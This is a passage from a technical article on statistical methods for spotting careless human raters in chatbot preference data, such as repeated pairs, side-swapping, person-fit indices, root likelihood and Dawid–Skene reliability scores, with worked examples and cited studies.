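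That seems slightly too harsh for raters who have judged many triples. The chance that a coin flipper avoids circles in 20 separate triples is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. But the check is much less sensitive to occasional lapses. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, and each comparison goes wrong with probability e. A circle appears if only the comparison of A with C goes wrong, or if the other two go wrong and that one does not. The total probability is:

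e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A rater who gets one comparison in ten wrong produces circles in 9% of triples. If the same rater judges one pair twice, the two choices differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e), or 18%. A repeated pair therefore reveals errors twice as often as a triple does, and uses two comparisons instead of three. The triple's advantage is that all three of its comparisons give new information for training.

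A circle shows that no single fixed ranking lies behind the three choices, but it doesn't show which choice was wrong, or that any was. Consider three answers about ibuprofen, ranked on accuracy, brevity and warmth:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

A fully attentive rater who compares answers on three criteria and picks whichever is better on two of them can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Amidei recognizes that people may change criteria between comparisons, and considers the check for such cycles less appropriate for broad questions such as overall quality, which most preference datasets ask about.

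The absence of a circle is also weak evidence that a rater was paying attention. A rater who always picks the longer answer never forms a circle, because lengths have a fixed order. Circles also cannot occur in datasets like Community Alignment, where raters pick the best of four answers, because each pick shows that the winner beat the three losers but not how the losers rank against each other.

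### Showing the same pair twice

Repeating an item avoids having to decide whether two items are related. Retest agreement is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same judgement both times. A builder must schedule the repeats while raters are still at work, but unlike an attention check, a repeated item does not need a known right answer.

To work out what a given level of agreement implies about attention, one needs a model of how the rater answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simple one. A rater attends to an item with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. Even an attentive rater may change their mind, and Liu and colleagues set the probability of this at δ/2. The halving makes δ run from 0, for someone who never changes their mind, to 1, for someone whose second choice is no better than a coin flip. The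 expected agreement is:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The probability of changing one's mind, f = δ/2, is easier to work with than δ. In terms of f, the formula becomes 1/2 + η(1/2 − f).

This formula assumes that a rater either attends to the item at both showings or guesses at both. That fits a rater who skips certain items, for example because the answers are very long. It does not fit someone whose mind wanders at unpredictable moments. For that person, attention is drawn afresh each time:

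- With probability η², the rater attends at both showings and makes the same choice with probability 1 − f.
- With probability 1 − η², at least one of the two choices is a coin flip, and they match half the time.

Adding these up gives:

P(same choice) = η²(1 − f) + (1 − η²)/2 = 1/2 + η²(1/2 − f)

The table compares the two formulas for raters who change their minds on one attentive judgement in ten (f = 0.1).

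| Share of items the rater attends to (η) | Agreement if attention depends on the item | Agreement if attention is drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | 82.4% |
| 80% | 82% | 75.6% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

An agreement rate of 70% therefore means that the rater attended to 50% of items under the first assumption and 71% under the second. Real lapses probably depend on both the item and the moment, so the true share may lie between these estimates. Both estimates also depend on f, which nobody observes directly. If f were 0.3 for a particular set of pairs, a fully attentive rater would also produce 70% agreement.

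### How much twenty repeats can show

With 20 repeats, the standard error of an agreement rate is √(a(1 − a)/20), where a is the true rate. This is about 9 percentage points for a true rate of 82.4% and 11 points for a rate of 60%. If a rater matches their earlier choice on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. That range includes the rates expected of both a rater who flips a coin on every item and one who attends to nine items in ten.

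A cut-off can still separate groups of raters reasonably well. Suppose a builder flags everyone who matches on 13 or fewer of 20 repeats. If attention is drawn afresh and f is 0.1, this rule flags:

- 94% of raters who flip a coin every time
- 75% of raters who attend to half the items
- 5% of raters who attend to 90% of the items

Smaller differences in attention require many more repeats. Distinguishing a fully attentive rater from one who attends to 80% of items, with a 5% error rate in each direction, takes about 70 repeats if attention varies independently each time an item is shown, and about 200 if it depends on the item. Twenty repeats are enough to identify raters who barely read the items, but not to rank the rest.

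### Why an expert may do worse than the rater's own memory

Companies often check raters by having an expert judge a sample of the same pairs. The trouble with preferences is that a careful rater can disagree with a careful expert. Liu and colleagues show how much this weakens the check. Let p be the probability that an attentive rater prefers the first answer, and let p_e be the same probability for the expert. For each pair, define

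c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

and let c̄ be its average over all pairs. The rater then agrees with the expert with probability 1/2 + ηc̄/2. This is the same as their formula for repeated items, except that c̄ replaces 1 − δ. Whichever of these two numbers is larger makes the agreement rate depend more strongly on attention.

If both p and p_e are 0.7 for every pair, c̄ is only 0.16. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin flipper. If the same rater changes their mind on one repeat in ten, they agree with themselves 90% of the time. The lower limits that Liu and colleagues derive for the estimation error shrink with the square root of the number of checks, so the expert would have to inspect about 25 times as many pairs as there are repeats to reach the same limit. When p and p_e are both 0.95, c̄ rises to 0.81, and comparing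 raters with the expert works about as well as repeating items.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how many labels an expert would need to inspect in four preference datasets, using preference probabilities from the data or from trained preference models. In three of the datasets, most pairs were close, and even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth had mostly clear pairs and needed far fewer. They also compared expert checks with self-consistency checks on two of the datasets. Over a wide range of sample sizes, an upper bound on the errors of self-consistency checks was below the lower bound for expert checks.

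This advantage depends on pairs being close because people hold firm but different preferences. If 70% of people firmly prefer one answer and 30% firmly prefer the other, each person repeats their own choice, and repeats work well. But a population can also split 70 to 30 because everyone is torn and picks the first answer on 70% of occasions. A careful rater then repeats their choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, which is also how often they agree with an equally torn expert, so repeats lose their advantage.

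*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) discusses probability matching, in which someone who leans 60 to 40 towards an option picks it 60% of the time. The paper cites research that has found this pattern in thousands of people, as well as in ants, fish and pigeons. Someone who chooses this way with that leaning agrees with their earlier choice only 52% of the time when shown the same item again.

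A careful rater can therefore look inattentive when the repeated pairs are close in quality. If all of a rater's repeats have f = 0.3, the cut-off of 13 out of 20 flags that rater 39% of the time, even with perfect attention. A builder could reduce this risk by repeating only pairs with a clear difference in quality, but these are also easier for skimmers to answer consistently, so the check would catch fewer of them.

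### Four raters and the need to swap sides

Even a perfect score on repeated items can have several causes. The table shows four raters' expected agreement with their own earlier choices when the software repeats a pair with the answers on the same sides and when it swaps them. Agreement means picking the same answer, whichever side it is on.

| Rater | Same sides | Swapped sides |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, changes their mind on one repeat in ten | 90% | 90% |
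| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

If a repeated item keeps its answers on the same sides, a rater who always clicks left agrees with themselves every time and looks more reliable than a careful rater. Swapping the answers reveals the pattern, because this rater then picks a different answer every time. If only half of the repeats are swapped and the results are combined into a single figure, the rater scores 50%, the same as someone choosing at random. A builder who uses both kinds of repeat should report their agreement rates separately. The difference between the two rates measures how much the rater's choices depend on the side.

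Clayton and colleagues recommend swapping for two further reasons. People who recognize a repeated question might give their old answer without reading, and they might complain that the survey is broken. In three studies that randomly assigned the order, agreement was 83% to 87% with swapped sides and 86% to 89% without. The difference was 2 to 3 points in each study, so few respondents can have been choosing purely by side, though even a small average difference might come from a few people who always click left.

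No retest catches a rater who always picks the longer answer. This rater never contradicts themselves, whatever order the answers appear in, so they would rank at the top on retest agreement, above a careful rater who occasionally changes their mind. Liu and colleagues propose contracts that tie pay to this measure.

Detecting a rater who follows a fixed rule requires repeating an item with something irrelevant changed. For instance, the builder could add a needless paragraph to the answer the rater rejected and show the pair again. A rater who always picks the longer answer would switch to the padded one, while a careful reader would usually have no reason to. However, the builder has to guess which rule to test, and would need a separate check for raters who always pick the answer with a list or a confident first sentence.

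### Retests in practice

Few researchers who work with annotated text measure retest agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers (0.07%) in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. Many of those papers collected no annotations, so the share among papers that could have reported it must be higher. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone had ever done such a check, and another called it "low-hanging fruit".

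The best evidence on repeated choices between two options comes from conjoint survey experiments. In these, people choose between two profiles, such as candidates or housing developments, each described by a list of attributes. The task resembles labeling a preference pair, although the profiles are much shorter than most chatbot answers. Clayton and colleagues asked people to repeat such choices within one survey or after a week or more. In a housing survey of volunteers, people made the same choice 88% of the time within a sitting and 79% of the time two weeks later.

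Memory did not seem to inflate the figures much. In one survey, 134 people made six choices between hypothetical migrants. The last choice repeated the first with the sides swapped, and 81% made the same choice both times. When the researchers then asked how they had reached their answer and whether anything had given them second thoughts, nobody mentioned having seen the pair before. A chatbot's answer may be easier to remember than a table of attributes, so longer gaps between repeats would be sensible for preference pairs.

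The results also show that retest agreement is only loosely related to passing attention checks. In a study of 205 online workers who answered twice, a week apart, those who passed a check agreed with themselves 81% of the time and those who failed 69%. In another study, 503 people answered three repeated questions within one survey. Agreement averaged 80% both for those who passed a check and for those who failed, although only 25 people failed. Clayton and colleagues conclude that attentive people are more consistent but still agree with themselves only about 75% to 80% of the time.

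Their explanation is "swapping error", in which people have a stable preference but sometimes pick the other option by mistake. If each choice goes wrong with probability e, agreement is 1 − 2e(1 − e), so a rate of 80% implies that about 11% of choices are mistakes. The formula is the same as the one for attention drawn afresh with f = 0, because a rater who flips a coin gets it wrong half the time. Under that model, 80% agreement would mean that people who had passed an attention check attended to only 77% of items, unless some of the disagreement came from honest changes of mind.

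Clayton and colleagues found in their housing studies that differences between pairs accounted for 0.3% of the variation in agreement within a sitting, and respondents' characteristics for 8.4%. They attribute the rest to random error. These percentages understate real differences, because two choices either match or don't, and such a yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict even when its probability is known. If the probability of a match varied between people by 6 points around an average of 85%, that would account for less than 3% of the variation.

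Retest agreement varied more with age than with most features of the choices. In a survey about news articles, agreement in the first round was 66% among people aged 18 to 24 and 86% among those aged 55 or over. Filtering on retest agreement would therefore have removed younger respondents disproportionately. The data don't show whether younger respondents read less carefully or held weaker preferences.

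A smaller study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used repeated items with chatbot answers. Eight people rated how similar two answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of their pairs again, with the answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. They also saw two "catch" items, in which the two answers were identical and the correct rating was 5. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form separately.

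On the catch items, 46 of 48 ratings were correct and the other two were 4s. On the repeats, 16 of 24 ratings of overall similarity matched the first rating exactly, as did 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. So people who were clearly paying attention still changed between a fifth and a third of their repeated ratings, though never by more than one point. An analyst who requires exact agreement on a five-point scale will mistake these small shifts for inconsistency, and should instead allow a difference of one point or use the average change.

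Three repeated items are enough to check the group but not each person, because someone who reproduces three-quarters of their ratings has a 42% chance of reproducing all three. The catch items would also need changing for a preference task. When two answers are identical, neither is better, so a rater can respond correctly only if the page has a tie button. Without one, such items only measure whether a rater favors one side when the answers are the same.

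Repeats can also separate random changes from a gradual shift in standards. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies a rhetorical figure in research papers. Two annotators labelled examples of it, and one of the available labels was "annoying". Each annotator had 80 hidden repeats. The first kept the same label on 61 and the second on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, which looks like ordinary indecision. If nearly all the changes had gone one way, a shifting standard would have been a more likely explanation than inattention.

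### How many repeats a dataset can afford

Repeated items take paid time and can affect the behavior they measure. Amidei cites the methodologist Krippendorff's warning that retesting lengthens the job, giving raters more opportunity to become tired or careless. Harvey and colleagues report that there is no agreed practice for retests, including how long to wait before showing an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, but do not specify how small it can be.

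If repeats make up 5% to 8% of a rater's tasks and the builder wants 15 to 20 repeats per rater, each rater must complete between about 190 tasks (for 15 repeats at 8%) and 400 tasks (for 20 repeats at 5%). The average rater in HH did far more than that. But even at 8%, the median rater would have seen only about five repeats in Community Alignment and one or two in PRISM.

Five repeated items make a poor test when there are only two options. A rule that flags anyone with two or more mismatches would catch 81% of coin flippers. If f is 0.1 and attention varies independently each time an item is shown, it would also flag about 21% of raters who attend to 90% of items. With four options, as in Community Alignment, a random clicker matches their earlier choice only a quarter of the time, so the same rule would catch 98% of them.

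Builders with short sessions could give every rater a few repeated items, then give more to those who contradict themselves. They can also pool results across raters. Two repeats from each of 1,000 raters give almost no information about any one rater, but together they measure the average agreement rate to within about 2 percentage points.

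## Indices of misfit: comparing a rater with other raters or with a model

Indices of misfit measure how probable a rater's answers are, given other people's answers or a model of the rater's own tastes. They use ordinary choices, so they can detect random clicking even when no pair appears twice. However, a careful person with unusual tastes also gives improbable answers.

### Distance from the average respondent

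Ilagan and Falk (2022), in *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions*, give this formula for Mahalanobis distance:

D = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the list of one person's answers, m is the list of average answers in a reference sample, and S is the table of variances and covariances among the items. Multiplying by the inverse of S makes a gap between two answers count for more when those items usually go together. For two items with correlation r, and answers z₁ and z₂ measured in standard deviations from the average, the formula becomes:

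D = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose "I worry a lot" and "I often feel tense" correlate at 0.8. Someone one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 0.4/0.36, or 1.1. Someone one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of 3.6/0.36, or 10. If answers follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of people score that high.

But a person three standard deviations above average on both items also has a distance of 10. These two answers agree perfectly with each other, and the person may simply be very anxious. *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV* likewise notes that a large distance on an intelligence test can come from extreme scores or from uneven ones.

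The index also depends on a mostly attentive sample. Ilagan and Falk warn that if careless answers or bots badly contaminate the reference sample, attentive humans may become the outliers. According to *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, the distance works well when random answers are spread evenly over the scale but fails when they cluster around the midpoint, because midpoint answers lie close to the average. The same could happen when raters score model outputs from 1 to 5, but not when they choose between two answers, since that choice has no midpoint.

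For preference pairs, code each choice as 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, regardless of the side of the screen, and let p_j be the share of raters who prefer A in pair j. If choices on different pairs are unrelated, the distance is:

D = Σ (x_j − p_j)² / (p_j(1 − p_j))

When raters split 90 to 10 on a pair, siding with the majority adds 0.11 to a rater's distance and siding with the minority adds 9. Random clicking adds 4.6 on average, compared with 1 for attentive raters. When the split is 60 to 40, random clicking adds only 1.08 on average. Nearly all the evidence against random clickers therefore comes from lopsided pairs, where disagreeing with the majority also adds the most to a careful rater's distance. The full formula with S is harder to use because it requires more raters than pairs, and all the raters must have judged the same pairs.

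The person-total correlation is simpler: it is the correlation between one person's answers and the sample's average answers, and low values are suspicious. Suppose 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of raters prefer A in five pairs. A rater who always sides with the majority picks A, A, A, B, B and scores 0.92. A rater who always opposes the majority scores −0.92, and raters who choose by coin flip average about 0.

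Over many pairs, a strongly negative score is good evidence against random clicking. A rater who consistently chooses the less popular answer must be responding to something in the answers, even if it is only their length. But a rule that flags low scores ranks this rater as more suspect than one who clicks at random. Analysts should therefore treat scores near zero and scores well below zero as different findings.

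If the more popular answer in each pair is always labeled A, a rater who always agrees with the majority picks A every time. Their choices are then constant, so any correlation with them is undefined. Assigning the labels at random avoids this.

### How surprising each answer is

Person-fit statistics replace the sample average with a model that predicts each answer. The standardized log-likelihood, lz, is one of the most popular. It comes from educational testing, where the model usually gives each person an ability θ (the Greek letter theta) and each question a difficulty b_j and a sharpness a_j:

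P_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

P_j is the probability that this person answers question j correctly. For preference pairs, θ could be a taste for detail and P_j the probability of picking the more detailed answer. With u_j equal to 1 if the person did so and 0 otherwise, the statistic is:

lz = Σ w_j(u_j − P_j) / √( Σ w_j² P_j(1 − P_j) ), where w_j = log(P_j / (1 − P_j))

The weight w_j is large when the model makes a confident prediction, so a choice that contradicts a confident prediction lowers lz more than one that contradicts an uncertain prediction. Suppose the model gives a rater probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of picking the more detailed answer in five pairs. Picking the more detailed answer every time gives an lz of 0.97. Picking the shorter answer only in the last pair gives 0.62, only in the first pair gives −0.91, and in the first two pairs gives −2.79. The usual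 cut-off is −1.645. About 5% of attentive people should fall below it if the test is long enough for lz to follow a normal distribution.

The very anxious person with a Mahalanobis distance of 10 would probably pass this test, because a high θ predicts high answers to both items. The lz statistic flags people whose answers vary across items in ways the model doesn't predict. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* notes that patients may fit a health questionnaire badly because they have severe problems in one area and not in others. A rater who wants detailed medical answers but brief recipes would also fit badly if the model assumes that each rater has a single preference for detail across all topics.

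Careless respondents can also weaken detection by distorting the model. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, cite simulations in which the detection rate fell from 96% to 76% as the share of careless respondents rose from 10% to 30%. Those simulations used lz\*, a version of lz that corrects for estimating θ from the same answers. Without that correction, lz varies less than the theory assumes and flags too few people. Chen and colleagues propose first sorting respondents into clusters, for example by accuracy and speed, then fitting the model to the cluster that seems to be making an effort. In their simulations, this helped when careless respondents had been careless on most of the test.

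### Fitting one rater's own tastes

Market researchers use choice-based conjoint surveys, which resemble those of Clayton and colleagues but ask about products, to estimate how much each person values features such as brand and price. Someone who answers at random should be hard to predict even from their own estimated tastes. Root likelihood (RLH) measures how well the fitted model predicts a person's choices by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to them.

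*Consistency Cutoffs to Identify "Bad" Respondents in CBC, ACBC, and MaxDiff* (Orme, 2019) describes how to set a cut-off for root likelihood (RLH). The researcher simulates about 300 respondents who answer the same survey at random, estimates their preferences in the usual way, and finds the RLH that 95% of them fall below. Real respondents who score below that value are suspect.

For example, suppose the model includes only one preference, for longer answers, and a rater picks the longer answer in four of five pairs.

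1. The fitted probability of picking the longer answer is 4/5, or 0.8.
2. The model gives probability 0.8 to four of the choices and 0.2 to the fifth. Their product is 0.082, and its fifth root is 0.61. That is the rater's RLH.
3. Random raters can produce 32 equally likely sequences of five choices, so here one can list them instead of simulating:

| Longer answers picked | Share of coin flippers | RLH after fitting |
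|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 1 or 4 | 31.25% | 0.61 |
| 0 or 5 | 6.25% | 1.00 |

4. Only 94% of coin flippers fall below 1.00, so even a perfect score does not clear a 95% cut-off. Five choices are too few. With 100 choices, the cut-off drops to about 0.51, and a rater who picks the longer answer 70% of the time passes with 0.54.

Every coin flipper in the table scores above 0.50, the value for a rater whose choices the model cannot predict at all. The scores are higher because the model predicts the same choices it learned from. If a coin flipper happens to pick the longer answer four times, the model fits a preference for long answers to that rater and then uses it to predict those four picks.

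The effect grows with the number of preferences in the model. Sawtooth Software's *False Positives in the Test for Identifying Random Respondents* (2020) describes a survey with ten choices among three products, where the chance level is 0.33 but the 95% cut-off was 0.549. The products had eight features with 26 levels in total, so the model had to estimate 18 separate preferences from ten choices.

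RLH and lz both rescale the log of the probability of all the rater's choices, but only lz subtracts that log probability's expected value under the model. If a model fitted to one rater's choices shows no preferences, it predicts 50% for every option, so no choice is surprising and lz does not flag the rater. RLH is still low in this case, which makes it the better index of random clicking when the model is fitted to one rater. But RLH is also low for a careful rater whose pairs were all closely matched.

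### How often the simulated cut-off is wrong

Sawtooth Software, which sells these survey programs, tested the method on simulated respondents with real customers' preferences and a realistic amount of random error. The cut-off wrongly flagged 6.3% of them in the survey above. In a second survey, where people picked the best and worst of five items, it wrongly flagged just under 8% when each item appeared three times, 11% when it appeared twice and 19% when it appeared once.

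The detection rate turned out to be lower than the intended 95%. Chrzan and Halversen (2020), in *Diagnostics for Random Respondents in Choice Experiments*, mixed simulated random respondents into a sample of 2,400 simulated valid ones and fitted everyone together, as would happen with real data. The results for choices among three products were:

| Choices per person | Random respondents caught | Valid respondents wrongly flagged |
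|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 2% |
| 10 | 80% | 6% |
| 5 | 73% | 18% |

Chrzan and Halversen found that random respondents get a higher RLH when the software fits them alongside valid ones. They don't explain why, but it is probably because the fitting method assumes that each person's tastes come from a distribution shared by the whole sample. When every respondent is random, that distribution is narrow and pulls everyone's estimates towards no preference. Valid respondents widen it, which lets the model fit the random respondents' noise more closely. Adding simulated random raters to the real data before fitting might therefore give a better cut-off.

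Error rates for real people are probably higher than these, because the simulated valid respondents followed the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted to them. Real people may weigh features in ways the model cannot represent. The features themselves are also uncertain in preference data, because an analyst of chatbot answers has to choose them (length, formatting and caution, for example), whereas a conjoint survey lists them. A rater who judges medical answers by drug safety may look random to a model that includes only length and bullet points.

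The index also misses people who choose by a simple rule. Orme warns that a respondent who always picks the cheapest product gets a high RLH because their choices are highly predictable. A rater who always picks the longer answer would also get a high RLH. If the survey is long enough, Orme still recommends deleting respondents who fall below the cut-off on that evidence alone, and combining RLH with response times and other checks for the rest.

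### Sorting raters by noise

A cut-off on RLH is applied after the model is fitted, so random respondents have already influenced the estimated tastes of everyone else. In *Gremlins in the Data*, Howell, Ebbes and Liechty (2021) instead use a model that estimates people's tastes and, at the same time, groups people by how noisy their choices are. "Gremlins" are people whose noise overwhelms any signal about what they want. The software described in the manual *RGremlinsConjoint* (2023) uses two groups by default and fixes the scale of the first at 1.

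For a preference pair, one can write the idea by adding a noise level σ (sigma) to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/σ))

At a reward gap of 2, a rater in the noisy group (a "gremlin") with σ = 5 picks the better answer 60% of the time, compared with 88% under the usual formula (σ = 1). The noisy group's choices then have less influence on the estimated tastes, without anyone having to delete those choices.

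Under this formula, a gap of 2 with σ = 5 gives the same probability as a gap of 0.4 with σ = 1, so we cannot tell from one rater's choices whether the rater has strong tastes and clicks carelessly or has weak tastes and reads carefully. To separate the two, the model has to rely on how tastes are distributed in the rest of the sample. Economists have disagreed about the same question for ordinary shoppers. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the argument that much of the apparent variation in what people value is variation in how randomly they choose.

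Howell and colleagues argue that consistent choices come from people who are engaged and have enough experience with the product and the task. By the same reasoning, the noisy group will include some attentive people who lack that experience. For example, a rater who has never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets might well be placed in the noisy group even if they read closely.

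### Estimating raters and labels together

When several raters judge the same pairs, an analyst can estimate how reliable each one is without modeling anybody's tastes. The standard approach goes back to Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label when a particular one is true. These probabilities form the rater's confusion matrix. Since nobody knows the true labels, the method alternates between two steps:

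1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item, giving more weight to raters who currently seem accurate.
2. Re-estimate each rater's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with those probabilities.

Suppose three raters have current estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and they vote A, B and B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the support for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the support for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though two of the three raters chose B. In the next step, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the others for 0.2 each. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

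*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference data with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of three probabilities, one for each true label, that they label it correctly. If a rater ignores the answers, the true label doesn't affect how often they choose each label, so the three probabilities add up to 1 and the score is 1/3. A rater who never chooses a tie but labels every other pair correctly scores 2/3, because they get every true tie wrong.

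In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters and about four judgements per pair, the average score was 0.646. A few raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had given very few labels, so the lowest scores reflect a shortage of data more than bad work.

HelpSteer2 comes without rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each judgement in the record as a stand-in for the rater, with the first judgement of every pair counting as "rater 0", and so on. The scores for the six positions ran from 0.479 to 0.699. The positions differed systematically, for example in how high their ratings were, which may reflect how the file was assembled. But because the positions don't correspond to six people, the range of scores can't show that any person was careless.

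### Whether the reliability scores improved training

Huang and colleagues used the scores to replace the plain vote on each pair with the estimated true label, and they dropped pairs whose estimated label was a tie. They also used the scores to give disputed pairs less weight in training. When raters are equally reliable, their formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-one vote a weight of 0.59.

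They compared this with ordinary training across two small language models, two datasets, three training methods and three automatic measures of quality, for a total of 36 comparisons. The new method did better in 32, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. When Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the new method raised the win rate on a benchmark of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. In the same setup with Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came on HelpSteer2 with a training method that had performed very badly without the correction. One of those win rates rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the model's 31.6% before any of this training.

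These are useful gains, but it's unclear how much of them comes from identifying unreliable raters. In MultiPref, the estimated labels raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so training used about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Most of the benefit came from this step; the weights alone did not raise the 43.7% win rate. Huang and colleagues also tried removing judgements that raters had marked as unsure, which raised the win rate to 45.2% but removed only 4% of judgements. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs by a simple rule, such as the closeness of the vote, without estimating anything about the raters.

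### Careful raters with minority tastes

Huang and colleagues say that their "true" preference is a statistical device and is not meant to force a single correct answer. But the scores still measure each rater against it, so they penalize raters whose preferences differ from the majority's.

Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer thorough answers and 30% prefer concise ones. The two groups disagree on 40% of pairs and agree on the rest, and raters choose the answer they prefer on 90% of the pairs they read. If the estimated labels match the majority's preferences, a careful majority rater matches them 90% of the time. A careful minority rater matches them 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. A majority rater who reads only one pair in five and flips a coin for the rest also matches them 58% of the time. The reliability score is therefore the same for both, and down-weighting both would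 move the chatbot further towards thorough answers.

The weights for disputed pairs have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues report that high-weight pairs tend to have verifiable answers, while low-weight pairs often involve creative writing or subjective advice. In those areas, disagreement is least likely to be an error.

A model of the rater's own tastes avoids this, because it can easily predict a rater who reliably prefers concise answers, even if few others do. A single strong taste also shows up within a few comparisons. A rater who picks the concise answer 90% of the time has a 74% chance of picking it in at least nine of ten pairs, while a rater who chooses at random has a 2% chance of favouring either the concise or the longer answer that often. But most people care about several things at once, and each additional taste requires more choices to estimate. With few choices, the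 method used to fit the conjoint surveys also pulls each person's estimated tastes towards the sample average, which brings back some of the majority's influence. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per rater is enough to estimate perhaps one or two tastes.

If a dataset allows both approaches, the raters on whom they disagree are worth examining. A rater with a low reliability score but highly predictable choices is almost certainly not clicking at random. They may belong to a minority that the dataset ought to represent, or they may be picking the shorter answer every time to finish sooner. Finding out which requires looking at the pairs they rated.

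## How accurately the indices detect carelessness

A long run of left clicks or a low consistency score shows that a rater's answers are unusual, but not that the rater was careless. To find out how often unusual answers and carelessness occur together, researchers need raters they already know to be careless. The simplest way to get them is to ask volunteers to answer carelessly.

### People asked to be careless

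Goldammer and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind. In the first, 357 army conscripts described the man in the video after being randomly divided into three groups. One group answered all 60 items honestly, another answered the last third carelessly, and the third answered everything carelessly. The careless groups were told to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught. The second experiment repeated this with 341 conscripts and a questionnaire without reversed items.

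Two later experiments each had 481 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone honestly filled in a questionnaire about their own personality, then immediately filled it in again. The second time, about 120 people in each experiment answered carelessly throughout, and about 120 did so for the last third. This let the researchers compare each person's careless answers with their own careful ones. The researchers reported no accuracy figures for the remaining experiment because a check showed that its instructions had not worked.

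Goldammer and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen set of careless answers scores as more suspicious on an index than a randomly chosen careful set. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect index gives 1. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for carelessness in the last third and the second is for carelessness throughout. A dash means the index was not reliably better than chance.

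| Index | Conscripts, some items reversed | Conscripts, no items reversed | Online workers, first experiment | Online workers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even–odd consistency (resampled) | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
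| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Person-total correlation | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.91 |
| Guttman errors | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.84 |
| lz | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.72 | – / 0.71 |
| Average time per item | 0.68 / 0.87 | – / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| Longstring | – / 0.64 | – / – | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
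| IRV | – / 0.62 | – / – | – / 0.60 | – / 0.66 |
| Planted items | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.84 |

Resampled even–odd consistency repeats the calculation over several random splits of each scale. A Guttman error occurs when someone agrees with an unpopular statement but not with a more popular one on the same scale. The table leaves out four other person-fit statistics, none of which did better than the best indices shown.

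The indices of self-contradiction were the most dependable, and longstring and IRV were the weakest. The conscripts were trying not to get caught, so they had a reason to avoid obvious patterns. Longstring never exceeded 0.70 even for the online workers, who knew they would be paid whatever they did.

The most dependable indices in this ranking need related items, which preference data lack. Longstring is easy to compute but misses most careless people. Shuffling which response appears on which side reduces its false alarms but doesn't make long runs more common among careless raters.

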